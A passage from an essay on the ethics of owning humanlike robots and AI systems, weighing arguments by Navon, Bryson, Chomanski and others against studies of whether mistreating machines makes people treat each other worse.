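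| Being consistently rude and insulting to a voice assistant | 2.82 |

People who cared mainly about the machine's welfare would surely object more to killing it than to being rude to it. These answers make more sense if most respondents thought the machine wasn't sentient, and disliked rudeness because of what it suggests about the rude person. But Eriksson and colleagues didn't ask for reasons, and some respondents may have wanted organisations to keep the power to switch off a dangerous system. The survey also measured approval rather than conduct, so it can't show whether owning such a system makes anyone a worse person.

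### Navon's virtuous owner

Navon tries to describe how someone could own a humanlike robot without damaging his own character. He considers only robots that he is confident have no minds, and starts from a problem that Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues raised. Companies design social robots to resemble people, but also to belong to and obey their buyers. An owner who lets himself feel for his robot will still use it like a slave, while one who suppresses the feeling gets used to ignoring something that looks and sounds human.

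Navon models the robot owner on Maimonides's kindly master, who fed his slaves before he ate. Maimonides says the law lets a master work a heathen slave relentlessly, but that a virtuous master should treat him better. He should give the slave some of every dish, never shame him, speak to him calmly and listen to his complaints. Navon thinks human slavery is indefensible and applies these rules only to robots, whose owners should say "please" and "thank you" and should not shout at them or hit them.

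He also thinks we should call the robot a slave. An owner who treats a machine this courteously may start to think that it is a person and value it above real people, and the word is supposed to prevent this. If the robot were a conscious partner in the relationship, the owner would be a slaveholder. Since he finds that idea repugnant, he will remember that the robot is only a machine.

"I would be doing something terrible if it could feel, so it can't feel" is a dangerous way for an owner who isn't sure to reason. People talk themselves out of seeing minds in the animals they eat in much the same way, and the planters who told Morgan Godwyn that Africans weren't men had the same motive. Navon's confidence that the robots of 2021 couldn't feel was reasonable, but an owner who had reasoned this way for twenty years would find it hard to notice if a later model could.

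Navon also has to explain how slaveholding changed Sophia Auld, since he quotes Frederick Douglass's account of it. He argues that she was harmed by accepting her society's idea that she ought to treat Douglass as a chattel, not by owning a slave in itself. Hugh Auld's lecture to her against teaching Douglass to read is good evidence for this. But Douglass blamed irresponsible power, which the owner of a robot also has if the robot can't refuse, complain or leave.

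Navon answers that a machine built to obey never gives its owner a reason to impose her will on it. That would remove one cause of masters' rages, the resistance of slaves. But the owner would still get used to never having to wait for anyone or explain an order.

### Machines that nobody could wrong

In her 2010 paper *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots are property and that their makers have a duty not to build any that people would have obligations to. For instance, a manufacturer could back up each robot's memory so that nobody would have to risk a human life to save one from a fire. Bryson also feared that people who treat machines as persons would have less time and concern for actual persons.

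If every manufacturer followed Bryson's advice successfully, robot owners couldn't be reckless, because there would be no risk of suffering, and they would have no unwelcome truth to avoid. But her advice requires manufacturers to know which designs might produce feelings, and nobody has a reliable test for that. A company that sells millions of robots also has as strong a motive as Tom Skerry to leave the research unread. And a robot that certainly felt nothing could still give its owner practice in cruelty if it cried convincingly. Bryson can reply that manufacturers shouldn't make such robots, which would solve the problem but also rule out many products.

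In 2026 Tait defended a compromise under which AI systems would remain property but have welfare protections. The compromise is at least coherent because, as Robert Garner said of animals, the law can restrict owners without ending their ownership. A rule against the worst treatment would also limit the harm that reckless owners could do while it is unknown whether the systems are sentient.

A welfare law for machines that may be sentient would do less to improve their owners' characters than to protect the machines. An owner who spares his machine only because the law makes him is no kinder for it. He would also still have a financial motive to believe that the machine feels nothing, and might gain another if a finding of sentience brought more regulation. But the law would hold owners accountable for how they treat their machines, much as the mother whom Locke praised held her daughters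 accountable for how they treated their pets.

The philosopher Bartek Chomanski objects to making artificial servants even if they would be happy to serve. He accepts that making such a being might do more good than harm, but argues that its maker would still show something like the vice of manipulativeness by shaping another person's desires to suit himself. Some writers disagree, and see nothing wrong with a robot that has a mind like ours and truly loves doing laundry.

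This is a problem for Navon's answer about obedience. The owner of a willing servant never has to impose her will on it, but only because the designer has already done so. Judge Ruffin wanted a slave with no will of its own, and a designer could produce one without violence. It is less clear how far a customer shares the designer's vice. Someone who chooses the most submissive model seems to share the designer's attitude, but someone who inherits a servant may not.

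Chomanski's argument concerns beings with minds like ours, so it doesn't apply to a machine with no mind to manipulate. A designer who believed he was making a person would have the objectionable attitude even if he failed. Adam Bales also argues against making willing AI servants, but because he thinks doing so conflicts with their autonomy. His argument concerns what we would owe them, so it could succeed even if the designer had an excellent character.

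### Depravity in four possible futures

Fernandez and colleagues ask whether advanced AI systems will be conscious and whether society will believe that they are. The answers give four possible futures. In two of them, society is right and either recognises conscious machines or treats unconscious ones as tools. In the other two, it either attributes feelings to machines that have none or fails to notice that its machines can suffer.

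Fernandez and colleagues compare how four dangers vary between these futures. They rate the danger that AI systems will suffer as low where the systems aren't conscious. The danger they call "depravity", that people who treat AI systems inhumanely will become inhumane to each other, is present in all four futures. It requires only that people mistreat machines they interact with socially, so the researchers don't think it applies to someone who abuses a toaster.

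They expect the danger of depravity to be greatest where society doesn't believe that machines are conscious, because machines would then have the least protection. But believing that machines are conscious might not protect them much either. In one society they imagine, people accept that their AI systems are conscious and still treat them as we treat farm animals. These people would be like Baker, the planter who recognized a mother's grief but gave it no weight when he sold her child.

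Two owners in two of these futures could also behave identically, with the same evidence and motives, although only one of them was causing agony. That owner would have done something far worse, but it is hard to see how his *character* could be worse, since the only difference is a fact about the machine that neither could have discovered. If one of them could have discovered it and chose not to, he has Skerry's fault as well.

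As Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, the whole category depends on the factual claim that how people treat machines affects how they treat other people. They rely largely on a review by two Princeton psychologists for this claim, so their paper isn't separate evidence for it.

### Whether it carries over

In their review *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, Guingrich and Graziano (2024) describe two ways in which behaviour towards a machine could affect behaviour towards people. A man who shouts at a chatbot might get rid of his anger and shout less at his wife ("relief"), or he might get used to shouting at something humanlike that never objects, and shout at her more ("practice"). They think practice is more likely, especially with machines that people see as conscious, because people may then think about the machine in the same way as they think about each other.

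There is a market for objects that people can attack to relieve anger. The designer Michal Luria has made a cushion that shakes when someone stabs it with a sharp tool, and has proposed robots that react to pain. But research on anger in general suggests that venting it tends to leave people at least as aggressive as before.

The evidence that habits practised on machines carry over to people is weaker than the review suggests. In one study it describes, researchers followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. Some children gave commands in a loud, aggressive tone and began to use it with friends and family. One parent said that if he didn't listen, his son would shout at him, because shouting worked on the Google device. Levy feared this kind of effect, but children also shout at their parents in homes without voice assistants, and the study had no comparison group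 to show whether the devices made it more common.

In 2021 Alexis Hiniker and colleagues tested children's habits more directly. A talking character on a screen taught 22 children to say "bungo" whenever it spoke too slowly. Many of them later tried the word on a parent who began to speak slowly, often as a joke, but few tried it on a researcher who did the same. So children can carry a habit from a machine to a person, but these children seemed to know whom they could use it with. This fits John Doris's view that behavior depends heavily on the situation.

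Working with a machine may affect adults too. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend two and a half minutes working with a partner on a funny caption for a photograph. They told half of the participants that the partner was an AI and the other half that it was a person called Alex. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, with slightly different instructions. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor.

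Those who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower marks. The difference was *d* = 0.24 in the first experiment (500 people). In the second (526 people analysed), it was 0.24 when participants expected Taylor to see the mark and 0.21 when they didn't. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had worked with the "AI" would be the harsher judge about 57% of the time. The "AI" group had also been more demanding with their partner and treated it more as a means to an end, though they were no less polite.

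The study was careful, and the effect appeared twice. But no participants worked alone, so we can't tell whether a few minutes with a machine made people harsher or a few minutes with "Alex" made them kinder. Tey and colleagues measured the effect immediately and don't know how long it lasts. No one mistreated the machine, and giving a bad joke a low mark is far from cruelty.

An older experiment by Velez and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano describe, raises a similar possibility. After playing a video game with a partner, 184 people could share credits with a stranger. Among those whose partner had been helpful, people who believed the partner was human gave more than people who believed it was a computer. Help from a computer apparently didn't make people want to help others.

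Kim and McGill (2025), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found a danger in treating machines more like people, even though the evidence so far might suggest that we should. They argue that when a machine seems to have social and emotional abilities, people credit it with something like a human mind, though less of one than a person has. In their account, this shifts people's idea of a person towards their idea of the machine. In one of their experiments, people who had watched a robot dance were more willing to accept inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched a robot move objects.

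According to their *Methodological Details Appendix*, another experiment increased the machine form of dehumanisation but not the animal form, which the power experiments had produced. The machine form involves seeing less emotion in people, so this result is closer to the perception claim. It also supports Bryson's worry that people who humanise machines will think less of each other. But the experiment concerned how people saw machines, not whether they owned them or were cruel to them.

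*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the longest of these experiments. It randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they said the activity had affected their relationships.

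People who saw more of a mind in the chatbot reported a bigger effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), and mostly thought the effect was good. But they showed no greater change on the separate scale of social health. People who saw more of a mind in the word games also reported bigger effects from the games, so some participants may simply give high ratings to everything. The experiment tested friendly conversation and doesn't show how three weeks of insulting Replika would have affected people.

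None of these experiments had people mistreat a machine they owned, as a test of the carry-over claim would require. Such a test would be easier to run with robots than with slaves or animals. A researcher could give robot dogs to 400 people, lend identical ones to another 400, and ask half of each group to hit the dog every day for several months. She could then compare how quickly the four groups noticed pain in human faces and how patient they were with their children. The robots would not be harmed if they feel nothing, but the participants' children might be if Kant was right, which would be a good reason for an ethics committee to reject the study.
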